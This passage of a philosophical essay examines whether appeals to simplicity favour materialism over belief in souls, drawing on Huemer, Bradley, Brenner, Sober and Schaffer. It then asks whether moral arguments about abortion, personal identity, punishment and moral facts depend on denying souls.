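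This is a problem for Smart's argument that sensations are brain processes. If, as he held, no experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, and only a higher starting probability could favour materialism. According to Huemer, Smart gave up the appeal to simplicity in a 1984 essay on Occam's razor. He remained a materialist, but a materialist who gives up that appeal needs another reason to reject non-physical sensations.

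### Bradley's reply

Darren Bradley defends the appeal to simplicity in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories* (2017). He agrees with Huemer that the argument from the record of science is circular, but thinks the other three explanations apply to philosophy as well as they do to science.

On predictions, Bradley thinks Huemer has picked the wrong evidence. He thinks the question is whether each type of mental state goes with a single type of physical state. Which neural process goes with pain is irrelevant, since both sides can adjust to that. Reductive materialists have to expect a single physical type in each case, because they think each mental type is a physical type. Dualists can accept either result. If a dualist had thought strict correlations 50% probable, finding them would double the odds in favour of reductive materialism.

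Bradley is right about what finding these correlations would show. But as Huemer had pointed out, nobody has found them for mental types in general, and Bradley answers only that they would count if someone did. They also wouldn't count against dualists who believe in strict laws linking experience to the brain.

Non-reductive physicalists don't need one-to-one correlations, but Bradley thinks supervenience would support their view, since dualism allows two people with identical brains to have different experiences. Huemer had already argued that nobody could check whether supervenience holds, because we can't verify that two people are in exactly the same physical state, and a tiny physical difference might accompany a large mental one.

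Bradley makes a similar argument about the completeness of physics. Physicalism entails that physics is complete and dualism doesn't, so the appearance that it is complete supports physicalism. Huemer objects that physicalists were not risking refutation, because if they had found an unexplained event in the brain, they could always have posited an undiscovered physical cause. Bradley answers that they didn't need to risk refutation, because the appearance of completeness is more probable if physicalism is true than if dualism is, and that is enough for it to support physicalism.

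This is the argument from physiology again, and it doesn't favour physicalism over the view that experiences have no effects. Bradley acknowledges that completeness rules out some kinds of dualism and supports others. He compares this to learning that Bob has a furry pet, which makes it more probable that Bob has a dog but rules out a hairless breed.

To show that dualist theories outnumber theories with one kind of substance, Bradley adds more possible kinds. With n kinds there are n theories that allow exactly one, and n(n − 1)/2 that allow exactly two. Give each group a probability of 1/2 and divide it equally:

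| Possible kinds of substance | Theories with one kind | Probability of each | Theories with two kinds | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/6 | 3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/8 | 6 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/10 | 10 | 1/20 |

Bradley thinks we should allow for at least four kinds of thing, since before looking at any evidence we can't rule out biological substances, chemical substances, abstract objects, angels or Greek gods. Each one-kind theory then starts out more probable than any two-kind theory.

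But which side has the advantage, and how large it is, depends on how many kinds we list. If we list only the physical and the mental, dualism is favored over physicalism by two to one. If we list four kinds, physicalism is favored by 1.5 to one, which is small compared with the likelihood ratios that evidence about the brain can produce. Idealism has the same advantage over dualism as physicalism does. It is also odd to give a world of bodies and minds the same prior probability as a world of numbers and angels.

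Bradley replies to Huemer's point about limits that one kind of substance, two kinds, three kinds and so on do form an endless series. He grants that the main question is how the mental is related to the physical, but points out that any answer to it implies a number of kinds. This is fair, and the probabilities must fall eventually. Huemer thought it natural that they already fall between one kind and two, but he could not prove it.

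Bradley admits that his arguments apply only when one theory is strictly more complex than its rival, or strictly more flexible about the evidence. Often a theory is simpler than its rival in one way and more complex in another, and nobody has a settled method for weighing these differences.

### The same standard for science and philosophy

Brenner's *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics* offers a different defence, which begins by conceding more than Huemer does. Brenner thinks there are hardly any good arguments that simplicity is a sign of truth, even in science. We can't argue that simple theories have done better in the past, because for any simple theory that fits the data, infinitely many complex theories fit equally well. We can always add gremlins who make the instruments read as they do. And if we ask why simple theories should go on succeeding after 2050,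 the only answer seems to be that it would be simpler if they did.

Yet almost everyone rejects the gremlins. Brenner suggests that the preference for simplicity may be one of our basic assumptions, and that without it we would have to doubt much else that we believe. If we rely on it in science, we need a reason not to rely on it in philosophy, and he finds none. Critics say that scientists, unlike philosophers, can test their theories. Brenner answers that infinitely many theories remain after any number of tests, so scientists also need simplicity to choose among them.

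The demand for consistency is reasonable, since the undecided person who trusts well-supported medicine already relies on something like simplicity. But relying on simplicity does not commit them to materialism. Brenner notes that several classical Indian philosophers appealed to a "principle of lightness", on which we should prefer theories that posit fewer unobservable things, other things being equal. One of them, Vasubandhu, rejected both the soul and materialism.

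But Huemer's favoured explanation can deal with the gremlins without a basic preference for simplicity. Gremlins could make an instrument read anything, so if we suppose only that gremlins are responsible, the actual readings are very improbable. If we suppose that the gremlins always imitate ordinary physics, the readings are certain, but this is only one of countless things gremlins might do, so it starts with a tiny probability. If this works in general, we don't need a basic preference for simplicity to avoid believing in gremlins, but we have to ask in each case how much a theory could have accommodated.

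The philosopher of science Elliott Sober also judges appeals to simplicity case by case. In *Parsimony in philosophy* (2015), a chapter of his book *Ockham's Razors*, he considers the principle that we should evaluate philosophical theories by the criteria that scientists ought to use. He concludes that some philosophical appeals to simplicity succeed and others fail. His encyclopedia entry *Ockham's Razor* (2026) describes different uses of the razor, with no single principle behind them. For example, when it is plausible to infer that two correlated events have a common cause, the inference usually depends on empirical assumptions about those events.

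Sober thinks that simplicity does count in one part of the dispute about minds. Velasco (2018), in a review of *Ockham's Razors*, reports his argument that the identity theory uses fewer adjustable parameters than substance dualism and so should predict more accurately. The argument relies on work by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model with many adjustable numbers can fit the data we already have very closely, but it tends to fit accidents in them and so to predict new data badly. Akaike proved that we can estimate a model's predictive accuracy by the following score:

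score = log of the probability of the data on the best-fitting version of the model − number of adjustable parameters

In an invented example, an identity theorist holds that pain is neural process H. This theory has no numbers to estimate, because it implies that pain occurs whenever H does and never otherwise. A dualist has to estimate two, how often pain occurs with H and how often it occurs without H. If pain and H always occur together in the data, both models can fit the data perfectly, so the first term, which measures fit, is zero for each. The identity theory therefore scores 0, while dualism scores −2 because of its two estimated numbers.

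This is a real use of simplicity, and it doesn't presuppose materialism. But the comparison depends on correlations that researchers have yet to establish, because the identity theorist's model would fail if pain sometimes occurred without H and there were no errors of measurement. A dualist who starts with a strict law linking pain with H would also have nothing to adjust, and would score the same. The comparison doesn't count against souls in particular either, since a property dualist who left the two numbers open would lose the same two points. Velasco doubts Sober's argument too, but doesn't explain why.

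### Whether adding a soul is different

Huemer's arguments concern mental states, which both sides accept. In a note, he endorses Sober's earlier claim that reducing one thing to another isn't really a use of Occam's razor, because someone who does this doesn't deny anything the other side believes in. A materialist who says pain is a brain process still believes in pain. But someone who says there are no souls does deny something the other side believes in, so we have to check Huemer's four explanations again for this case.

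A person might have no soul, one soul, two and so on, which is an endless series of the kind Huemer couldn't find. Kant imagined a long series of thinking substances in what seemed from the inside to be one life. The probabilities must eventually fall as the number of souls grows, which gives us some reason to prefer one soul per person to fifty. But it doesn't follow that none is more probable than one. A believer in souls can say that one is special because each of us seems to be a single thinker.

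Counting theories doesn't settle the dispute either, because views with souls and views without them both come in many versions. Believers in souls disagree about whether a soul takes up space, whether the brain produces it and what it can do by itself. If we start by giving all kinds of soul a combined probability of 1/2, and there are ten equally probable versions, each version gets only 1/20. Someone who defends one particular kind of soul therefore can't claim the probability that belongs to all of them.

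The view that there are no souls does gain support from its sharper predictions. Most versions of it imply that nobody thinks without a working brain. Believers in souls can accommodate this by saying that the soul needs the brain, but they could also have accommodated patients who reasoned under general anaesthetic or described pictures hidden above their beds. That flexibility counts against their view, as it did in the earlier calculation about five mental abilities.

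If simplicity matters because simpler views make sharper predictions, we must not count it twice. Someone who has taken account of the evidence from anaesthetics, brain damage and physiology has already given the view without souls whatever credit its sharper predictions earned. Giving it extra credit for being simpler would be the arbitrary step that Huemer warns against in the case of the lamp. Critics of the soul often present simplicity as a separate argument after the scientific ones, but on this account the scientific arguments already include much of its force.

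The exception is a soul that, as believers describe it, could never affect the evidence. Suppose it needs the brain for every thought and changes nothing in the brain. All the evidence is then equally probable with or without this soul, so the only question is how probable the soul was before we considered the evidence.

### Leaving souls out and denying them

If a theory doesn't need the soul, people can leave it out and suspend judgment about whether it exists, or they can conclude that it doesn't. Sober calls the first principle the razor of silence and the second the razor of denial. John Stuart Mill, for example, saw no point in explaining an event by A and B together when A is enough, but that gives us no reason to say that B is false.

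Probability theory gives a simple reason to say nothing about whether souls exist. Let A be the claim that brains produce our movements and B the claim that we also have souls. Neither "A and B" nor "A and not B" can be more probable than A alone. If A is certain and souls have a probability of 30%, "A and not B" has a probability of 70%. If souls have a probability of 60%, it has a probability of 40%. So the rule about conjunctions makes it safer to claim less, but it doesn't show that there are no souls.

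Giacomo Zanotti builds on a similar idea in *Physicalism and the burden of parsimony* (2021). He argues that the most promising reason to value parsimony in metaphysics is that it is a form of modesty, running less risk of being wrong, and that modesty does not in the end favour physicalism over dualism. One good reason to agree is that each side takes a different risk. Property dualists add non-physical properties, while physicalists claim that the physical facts settle all the others in every possible world, including worlds with other laws of nature. Someone who only denies that there are souls avoids the physicalists' risk, since they make no claim about other possible worlds. But they could still be wrong, so it would be most modest to say nothing either way.

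Velasco thinks that modesty can go too far. We believe that a lottery ticket will lose, even though we have no evidence that singles it out. He also imagines creatures that are afraid of people and extremely good at hiding. We wouldn't expect any evidence of them if they existed, but he thinks we should believe there are none rather than suspend judgment. On his view, a rational person can dismiss a claim that somebody has made up and that has nothing in its favour.

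Velasco also appeals to the history of science. When scientists found that the aether, phlogiston and vital forces explained nothing, people concluded that these things didn't exist. Nobody recommends staying neutral about vital forces. Velasco puts the soul and God on the same list, which no believer would accept, but his other examples are enough to make the point. He concludes that if the soul explains nothing, it doesn't exist.

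That conditional claim is reasonable, and it contains no premise about what minds are made of. But it still has to be shown that the condition holds. Velasco says that people who are unsure about substance dualism are unsure because they don't know whether an immaterial thing would be superfluous. Dualists such as Barnett, who argue that nothing with parts could be conscious, say that the soul does explain something. The comparison with invented creatures also needs care, because Velasco made them up to be undetectable, whereas people have believed in souls for reasons they were prepared to defend. If those reasons fail, an undetectable soul is in much the same position as the creatures.

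Some philosophers, including Uriah Kriegel, say that scientists leave unnecessary things out of their theories but never deny that they exist. Brenner answers with the example of common descent. Biologists deny that life on earth has several unrelated ancestors, because one ancestor is a simpler explanation of the features that all known organisms share. Brenner is right about the biologists, but their case is more like the lamp and computer going off together than like an undetectable soul. Separate ancestors could easily have had different chemistry, so shared features are more probable if there was one ancestor. The example supports denying souls that would have left traces, but it gives less support for denying a soul that leaves none.

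### Counting only what is fundamental

People who appeal to simplicity also disagree about what to count. Hubbard objected that non-reductive physicalists are no more economical than property dualists, because they also think that being in pain is a different property from any physical one. Physicalists have an answer if derivative things don't make a theory less simple. A thing is derivative if it exists because of more basic things, as a table exists because of its particles, and fundamental otherwise. If pain depends on nerve activity as a table depends on its particles, then believing in it doesn't make physicalism less simple, whereas dualists add something fundamental.

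In 2015 the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer proposed replacing the Razor, his name for the usual rule against multiplying entities without necessity, with the Laser, which forbids only the needless multiplication of fundamental entities. In *The Razor and the Laser*, Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra reject his arguments but think the idea behind the Laser is deep. They describe it as a distinction between what a theory is committed to and what counts against it.

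Schaffer's main example concerns two imaginary physicists. Esther's theory has 100 types of fundamental particle. Feng then discovers that these particles all consist of just 10 types of string. Feng's theory is obviously an improvement. But if we count everything, it has 110 types of thing and Esther's has 100, so the Razor seems to favour the wrong theory. If we count only what is fundamental, Feng's theory has 10 types and Esther's has 100, so the Razor favours Feng's.

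Baron and Tallant (2018), in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity*, reply that the two theories aren't equal in other respects. Feng's is deeper and more unified, which can outweigh its ten extra types of string. They also give a counterexample to the Laser. Charlie's theory has 10 types of string that make up 100 types of particle. Zibeon's explains everything Charlie's does, but in it the same 10 types of string make up only 20 types of particle. Zibeon's theory is better, and the Laser can't explain why, because both theories have the same number of fundamental types. Schaffer could answer that Zibeon's theory is more unified. But then defenders of the Razor can say the same about Feng's, so neither example settles whether to prefer the Razor or the Laser.

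Karen Bennett has a more direct argument for the Laser. If the fundamental things in a theory guarantee that certain derivative things exist, then believing in both is no riskier than believing in the fundamental things alone. In symbols, if A entails B, then P(A) = P(A and B). Thunder (2021), in *There is no reason to replace the Razor with the Laser*, accepts the equation but not the conclusion, because anything improbable about B has already lowered the probability of A. If A entails a contradiction, for example, A has a probability of zero. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.7 and then learns that it entails many further things may have to lower that probability.

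Thunder's point applies to pain. Suppose someone finds it very hard to believe that nerve activity alone could guarantee a feeling. If physicalism entails that it does, their doubt is a doubt about physicalism. Calling the feeling derivative doesn't remove the doubt, because that is what they doubt. So the Laser can't show anyone that physicalism is the simpler theory unless they already accept that physical states are enough for pain.

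The choice between the Razor and the Laser matters less for the soul as Descartes conceived it. Baron and Tallant compare a theory that has only material substance with one that has material and mental substance. The Laser favours the first, even if it contains far more derivative things, and so does the Razor when applied to kinds of substance. A soul that the brain produces is harder to classify. If the brain produces it only because of a law of nature that could have been different, the soul is something added to the physical world, as non-physical feelings would be. But if a working brain guaranteed a soul in every possible world, as particles in the right arrangement guarantee a table, the soul would be derivative, and people who count only fundamental things could not object to it on grounds of simplicity.

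## What moral arguments need from the rejection of the soul

Some philosophers deny the existence of souls when arguing for moral conclusions about abortion, punishment or how much we should care about our own distant future. If these arguments needed reductive materialism as a premise, anyone who doubted it could reasonably ignore them. But the best-known ones need only much weaker claims about what people are, and some hardly depend on whether there are souls.

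### When one of us begins to exist

Killing an embryo would be a more serious matter if we had once been embryos. McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that we never were. He denies that biologists can settle the question, because they can find out when a human organism begins but not whether we are organisms. Similarly, a metallurgist could learn everything about a bronze statue without learning whether it is the same thing as the lump of bronze, which existed before it.

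McMahan thinks that we are embodied minds. Each of us is, roughly, the part of a brain that sustains a capacity for consciousness. His view of early abortion follows in three steps:

1. One of us begins to exist only when a human organism acquires the capacity for consciousness.
2. A fetus does not acquire this capacity until about twenty weeks after conception.
3. So an abortion before then kills none of us. It prevents one of us from beginning to exist.

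To defend the first step, McMahan argues against Descartes's conception of the soul. He cites the effects of brain damage and of surgery that divides the brain, as well as problems raised by animals and twins. If everything that feels has a soul, cockroaches may have souls too, which few believers would accept. And if a soul arrives at conception, it is hard to say what happens to it when the embryo later splits into identical twins. Perhaps the soul splits and ceases to exist, but then a death occurs whenever identical twins form. Otherwise, one twin gets a new soul or has none, or the embryo had two souls from the start.

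Neither objection assumes materialism, but McMahan's conclusion about early abortion doesn't depend on them. He advises believers in Descartes's soul to date its arrival from the first signs of consciousness, since the soul is supposed to provide consciousness. A believer who takes this advice can accept all three steps of the argument, which requires only the premise that none of us is present before there is a capacity for consciousness. That premise excludes a soul that joins the embryo at conception, but not one that arrives twenty weeks later.

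The main rival to this premise is the view that we are human organisms, which begin at conception or within a couple of weeks of it. Many philosophers hold this view, including many physicalists, and it doesn't involve souls. McMahan (2007), in *Killing Embryos for Stem Cell Research*, says that the usual objection to the research rests on two assumptions, that we were once embryos and that we mattered as much then as we do now. He notes that both are compatible with a secular morality. A strict materialist could therefore oppose killing embryos.

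McMahan argues from unusual cases that we are not organisms. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would seem to go with it, leaving your old organism behind. Conjoined twins with two heads on one body are two people but apparently only one organism. Marquis (2003), reviewing the 2002 book, finds it hard to believe that we are not organisms. He points out that McMahan assumes that anything that is an organism must always be one, whereas many people think they are organisms now and will be something else after death. This dispute would continue even if everyone agreed that there are no souls.

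The second assumption, that we matter equally at every stage, is a moral claim. In the 2007 paper, McMahan tests it by imagining that a dictatorship has frozen thousands of children aged three to five, each of whom could be revived only if someone else's body supported the child for nine months. He expects many people would want to share the burden and some would volunteer. But almost nobody volunteers to carry the many thousands of embryos frozen in fertility clinics. This suggests that few people really think embryos have the same status as children, though people often fail to do what they believe they should.

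### The soul as the form of a body

Many Catholic philosophers who write about abortion are hylomorphists, who hold that the soul is the form of a living body. McMahan presents them with a dilemma. If the soul is only the way a body is organised, hylomorphism is, in Bernard Williams's phrase, "a polite form of materialism". A human soul would then be present only when the body's organisation allowed it to reason, which requires a well-developed cerebral cortex. So none of us would exist until months after birth, which McMahan thinks is reason enough to reject the view. If the soul is more than organisation, it is something like Descartes's soul.

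Aquinas accepted part of this reasoning. He thought an embryo first has the kind of soul a plant has, then the kind an animal has, and receives a rational soul only at forty days if male and ninety if female. He took the figures from Aristotle's mistaken observations of when fetuses start to move. Some modern hylomorphists answer that a human organism has the capacity for reason from the start, although it cannot yet use it. McMahan thinks they confuse a capacity with the potential to develop one. A newborn baby, for example, has the potential to have children but not yet the capacity.

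Oderberg, in *Hylemorphic Dualism*, defends a soul that is more than organisation but isn't Descartes's. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is a single thing composed of matter and a form, and the form is the person's rational nature.
2. To reason is to grasp concepts, which are abstract, universal and without extension.
3. Whatever is in a brain is concrete, particular and extended, so it cannot contain concepts. Reasoning is therefore not the activity of any bodily organ.
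4. Whatever can operate without matter can exist without matter.
5. So a person's soul can exist after the body has gone.

Oderberg denies that the soul is the person. He holds that a person survives death through the soul, their chief part, much as someone might survive as a living head if surgeons could remove the rest of the body.

Several objections to Descartes's soul don't apply to Oderberg's. Elisabeth asked how a soul could push a body, but Oderberg's soul is a form. It makes matter a living body and is not a second thing that pushes it. The pairing problem doesn't arise either, because Oderberg thinks a soul is the particular soul it is only because it has been the form of a particular body. He also expects brain scans to show activity when people think, since embodied people need their bodies to deal with the world.

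The evidence from physiology still applies, because Oderberg says the form directs and controls what happens in the body. If he means that particles in a living body move differently than they would under physical forces alone, physiologists could in principle detect the difference. If he doesn't, it is hard to see what the form contributes to movement beyond organisation.

The third step of the argument is also doubtful, because a thing can represent something universal without being universal. The printed word "dog" is a particular patch of ink, but it applies to every dog. Oderberg adds that the mind can grasp a potentially unlimited number of concepts and no organ could hold them all. But a finite system can also produce an unlimited number of results by combining a few elements according to rules, as arithmetic does. He could correctly reply that ink and calculators understand nothing,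 but then the difficulty is about understanding, not about a mismatch between abstract concepts and a concrete brain.

Still, McMahan can't answer Oderberg by refuting Descartes. He also needs the claim that an organism without a brain lacks the capacity to reason, and Oderberg thinks that reason has no bodily organ. Someone undecided about materialism will agree that an embryo cannot reason, but may still wonder whether it matters morally that the embryo belongs to a kind of being that normally comes to reason. A materialist could think it does.

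### Whether identity matters

McMahan thinks a fetus of more than twenty weeks is one of us, but that its death is much less bad for it than death would be for an older child. It has almost no memories, intentions or other mental connections to the life it would have had, so its present interest in that life is weak. To defend this, he adopts Derek Parfit's view that identity is not what gives us reason to care about our own futures.

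Parfit's main argument concerns a person who divides. In McMahan's version, you are one of three identical triplets. An accident ruins your body and brainstem and destroys the cerebrum (the large upper part of the brain) in both of your siblings. Surgeons put one half of your cerebrum into each sibling's body. The two halves were unusually alike, so two people wake up with your memories and character.

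1. If surgeons had saved only one half, you would have survived. People do survive strokes that destroy half of the cerebrum.
2. Each of the two people is related to you exactly as that single survivor would have been.
3. They cannot both be you, because they are two people, and nothing makes one of them you rather than the other.
4. So neither of them is you.
5. But your relation to each of them includes everything that would have made surviving as one person worth wanting.
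6. So what matters in survival is not identity but continuity of memory, intention and character.

A believer in souls can reject the third step by saying that your soul went with one of the halves, even if nobody could tell which. Parfit therefore needs to deny that there is a soul, or anything like it, that could make one of them you. In his view, a person's identity over time just consists in bodily and mental continuity. He called this view reductionism, but it reduces identity to continuity, not minds to matter. Someone who thinks memories and intentions are non-physical events can agree, much as Vasubandhu thought, that a person's life consists of a chain of them in a body, with no further owner.

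A believer in souls might reach Parfit's conclusion from Kant's series of thinking substances. If you learned that a new soul had replaced yours last night and taken over all your thoughts, you might decide that nothing important had happened. Others would feel they had died, and thought experiments can do little to settle the disagreement.

Parfit drew moral conclusions from the fact that mental connections weaken over time. Someone may reasonably care less about the distant future than about next year, and an old prisoner with few connections to the young man who committed the crime may deserve less punishment. These conclusions don't depend on what pain or memory consists in. But they conflict with the view that sameness of soul is what matters, because sameness of soul doesn't come in degrees.

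Marquis thinks McMahan's argument rests too much on imaginary surgery. McMahan would care about the two people who shared his divided brain, but not about replicas that a machine made from a recording of it. Marquis doesn't share that intuition. He also objects that McMahan gives up a promising account of why killing is wrong because it fails in a world of divided brains. That is a good reason for caution about McMahan's moral conclusions, whether or not people have souls.

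### Whether punishment needs a soul

Retributivists think wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they have done, even if punishing them does no further good. Consequentialists justify punishment only by its effects, such as deterring crime. In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, Greene and Cohen (2004) argue that retributivism depends on an illusion about choice. They think most people picture the mind as an "uncaused causer" that is separate from the brain and could always have chosen differently.

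Their main example is a man called Mr Puppet. Scientists chose all his genes and scripted every important event of his childhood so that he would become a criminal, and he kills someone in a drug deal. The method works on 95% of the people they design. Mr Puppet is rational, so the law would hold him fully responsible. But most of us feel that he isn't, because forces beyond his control made him what he is. Greene and Cohen then ask how he differs from anyone else. Nobody planned our genes and upbringing, but we didn't control them either. The argument can be put like this:

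1. People deserve to suffer for a choice only if forces beyond their control did not settle it.
2. Earlier events, the laws of physics and chance together settle every choice.
3. Nobody controls any of these.
4. So nobody deserves to suffer, and we can justify punishment only by its effects.

The second step requires the completeness of physics, at least for behaviour, but not reductive materialism. Greene and Cohen say so in a note, where they allow that souls may exist, provided that souls have no observable effects on the physical world. A property dualist who thinks that experiences have no effects could accept every step.

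Giving Mr Puppet a soul would not make him responsible. If the scientists had also chosen his soul, with its own character and inclinations, and it decided according to that character, he would still be acting on something he had not chosen. If it decided for no reason, the choice would be a matter of chance, and Greene and Cohen point out that random choices are no freer than determined ones. Some philosophers believe that a person can originate a choice that is neither determined nor random. It is hard to say what such a choice would be, and it is no easier to understand if an immaterial soul makes it. Some of these philosophers think human beings have this power without supposing that they have souls.

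Retributivists don't have to believe in uncaused choices either. Leibniz believed in immaterial souls and thought God had foreseen and arranged everything they would do, but he still held that some wrongdoers deserve punishment for its own sake. Many modern retributivists are compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes settled what they would do. The legal scholar Stephen Morse argues that legal responsibility depends only on whether an offender had a general capacity for rational choice, and that a cause in the brain is an excuse only if it impairs this capacity. *The Mind–Matter Dichotomy*, a recent review, therefore oversimplifies when it discusses guilt and punishment, because it describes dualists as believing in free will and materialists as believing that the brain constrains decisions.

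Greene and Cohen answer that compatibilism doesn't capture what people care about. They support this with a 1944 film in which a large triangle seems to bully a small circle. Viewers can't help seeing purposes and even blame in the moving shapes, but a woman with damage to the amygdala, a brain region important for social understanding, described the film without mentioning either. The film is good evidence that people readily see minds behind movement, but weaker evidence that they see those minds as uncaused. The reaction to Mr Puppet is better evidence for that, though a compatibilist can say that we are reacting to the scientists who manipulated him.

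Greene and Cohen also predict that people will blame criminals less as neuroscientists explain behaviour in more detail. *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing depends on how one conceives of reasons for incarceration* supports part of this prediction. When shown neuroscientific evidence, people who thought of prison as retribution tended to favour shorter sentences. But those who thought of prison as rehabilitation tended to favour longer ones, apparently because they assumed that a biological problem is harder to change. Greene and Cohen hope that giving up retribution will make punishment more humane, but these results suggest that it might not.

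### Whether people without souls have worth

Charles Foster fears that people who give up souls will also stop believing that human beings matter. In his blog post *Hang Onto Your Soul*, he protests against the claim that his loves and the effect of Bach's *Mass in B minor* on him are merely chemical events. He thinks the soul disappeared from educated opinion because people concluded that only matter exists, saw that souls are not material, and inferred that there are no souls. He calls the first of these beliefs a religious dogma.

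Foster is right that this inference begs the question, but none of the moral arguments above depends on it. He also thinks the soul is the most parsimonious explanation of almost all human intuitions, but he doesn't say how a soul would explain them, or why people without souls would be less likely to love one another or be moved by Bach.

Foster also says that without souls humans would have no intrinsic worth, but this doesn't follow. Agony is bad for the person who feels it, whether that person is an organism, a stream of experiences or a soul. McMahan thinks that killing a person fails to respect their worth, which he bases on capacities such as self-consciousness, not on an immaterial part. Foster's worry applies better to people who say that nothing exists except what physicists describe. Physicists don't describe worth, so these people have to explain what they mean by saying that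 humans have it.

### Moral facts

A chess player has a reason not to move a rook diagonally, but someone who doesn't care about chess can ignore it. Many philosophers think that moral reasons are different. On their view, an animal's suffering counts against hurting it whatever we want and whatever our customs are, and this fact doesn't reduce to facts about desires or conventions. Philosophers call such facts irreducibly normative. If only physical things and facts exist, there are no irreducibly normative facts, for the same reason that there are no souls.

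Someone who denies souls on the grounds that "only physical things and facts exist" cannot consistently defend an irreducible moral truth. Physicalists can avoid this conflict by identifying moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about suffering, or by saying that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts. Those who claim only that the physical fixes everything else may not need to do either, because most believers in irreducible moral facts agree that two acts alike in every other respect must be alike morally.

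Parfit believed in irreducibly normative truths and defended them in *On What Matters* (2011), so he couldn't have used that premise against souls. He didn't need it, because he rejected souls for lack of evidence. Greene and Cohen have to be more careful, because they say in another note that the law should rely only on facts that scientists can verify, since it serves people with many different beliefs. But scientists can't verify that we ought to promote future welfare, which is the moral basis of Greene and Cohen's proposal. Greene and Cohen can answer that the rule covers facts about human action and not basic values, but then retributivists can claim the same exemption for the principle that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, provided they don't base it on uncaused choices.

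J.L. Mackie argued in the 1970s that there are no objective moral values, partly because they would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". Jonas Olson has revived the argument, and Morton and Sampson (2014) examine several versions of it in *Parsimony and the Argument from Queerness*. One version assumes that facts are suspect if they aren't natural. They reply that this begs the question, because only someone who already believed that everything is natural would accept it. Critics of materialism make the same complaint about arguments against the soul.

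In another version, the reason to doubt that something exists is that it is unlike everything else. Morton and Sampson ask us to imagine a world like ours but without any physical things, and then to add one stone. The stone would be a fundamentally new kind of thing in that world, just as a moral fact would be in a world without moral facts. If being new in this way were a reason not to believe in something, it would also be a reason not to believe in stones.

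Morton and Sampson think the best version of the evolutionary argument against moral facts appeals to simplicity. Olson says that belief in binding moral rules helped our ancestors to cooperate, so we can explain the belief without supposing there are moral facts. Morton and Sampson reply that simplicity counts against moral facts only if some evidence is more probable without them than with them. Evolution would have produced the same moral beliefs in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

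They test this standard on witches who can do magic only when there is no chance of leaving evidence. They argue that we shouldn't disbelieve in these witches merely because the theory without them is simpler. But if anyone had magical powers, we would expect to see some people use them openly to get rich or cure diseases. Since we don't, we have evidence against magic in general, and so against the secretive witches.

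People who believe in moral facts can consistently reject some kinds of soul. If souls moved our bodies or reasoned without the brain's help, physiologists and doctors would probably have seen signs of it, just as we would probably have seen signs of magic. This evidence doesn't count against moral facts, because they aren't supposed to have effects. It also doesn't count against a soul that has no effects and needs the brain for every thought. But believers in moral facts can claim a reason for their belief that doesn't depend on explaining anything, because it seems obvious to someone in agony that the agony is bad, whereas few people claim to notice a soul of that kind.

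One problem with this defence of moral facts is that if we would have had the same moral beliefs without any moral facts, our having those beliefs is not evidence for the facts. Dualists face the same problem when they cite people's statements about pain as evidence, since a zombie would make the same statements.

Morton and Sampson may also have overlooked evidence against moral facts. Mackie's other main argument was that moral codes vary widely between societies. We would expect more agreement if there were moral facts that people could detect than if there were none, so lasting disagreement is some evidence against moral facts that are easy to detect. People who believe in moral facts can answer that these facts are hard to detect, and that self-interest and custom get in the way. Like the view that a soul needs the brain for all its thinking, this answer should get a lower starting probability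 if people adopt it only to fit the evidence.
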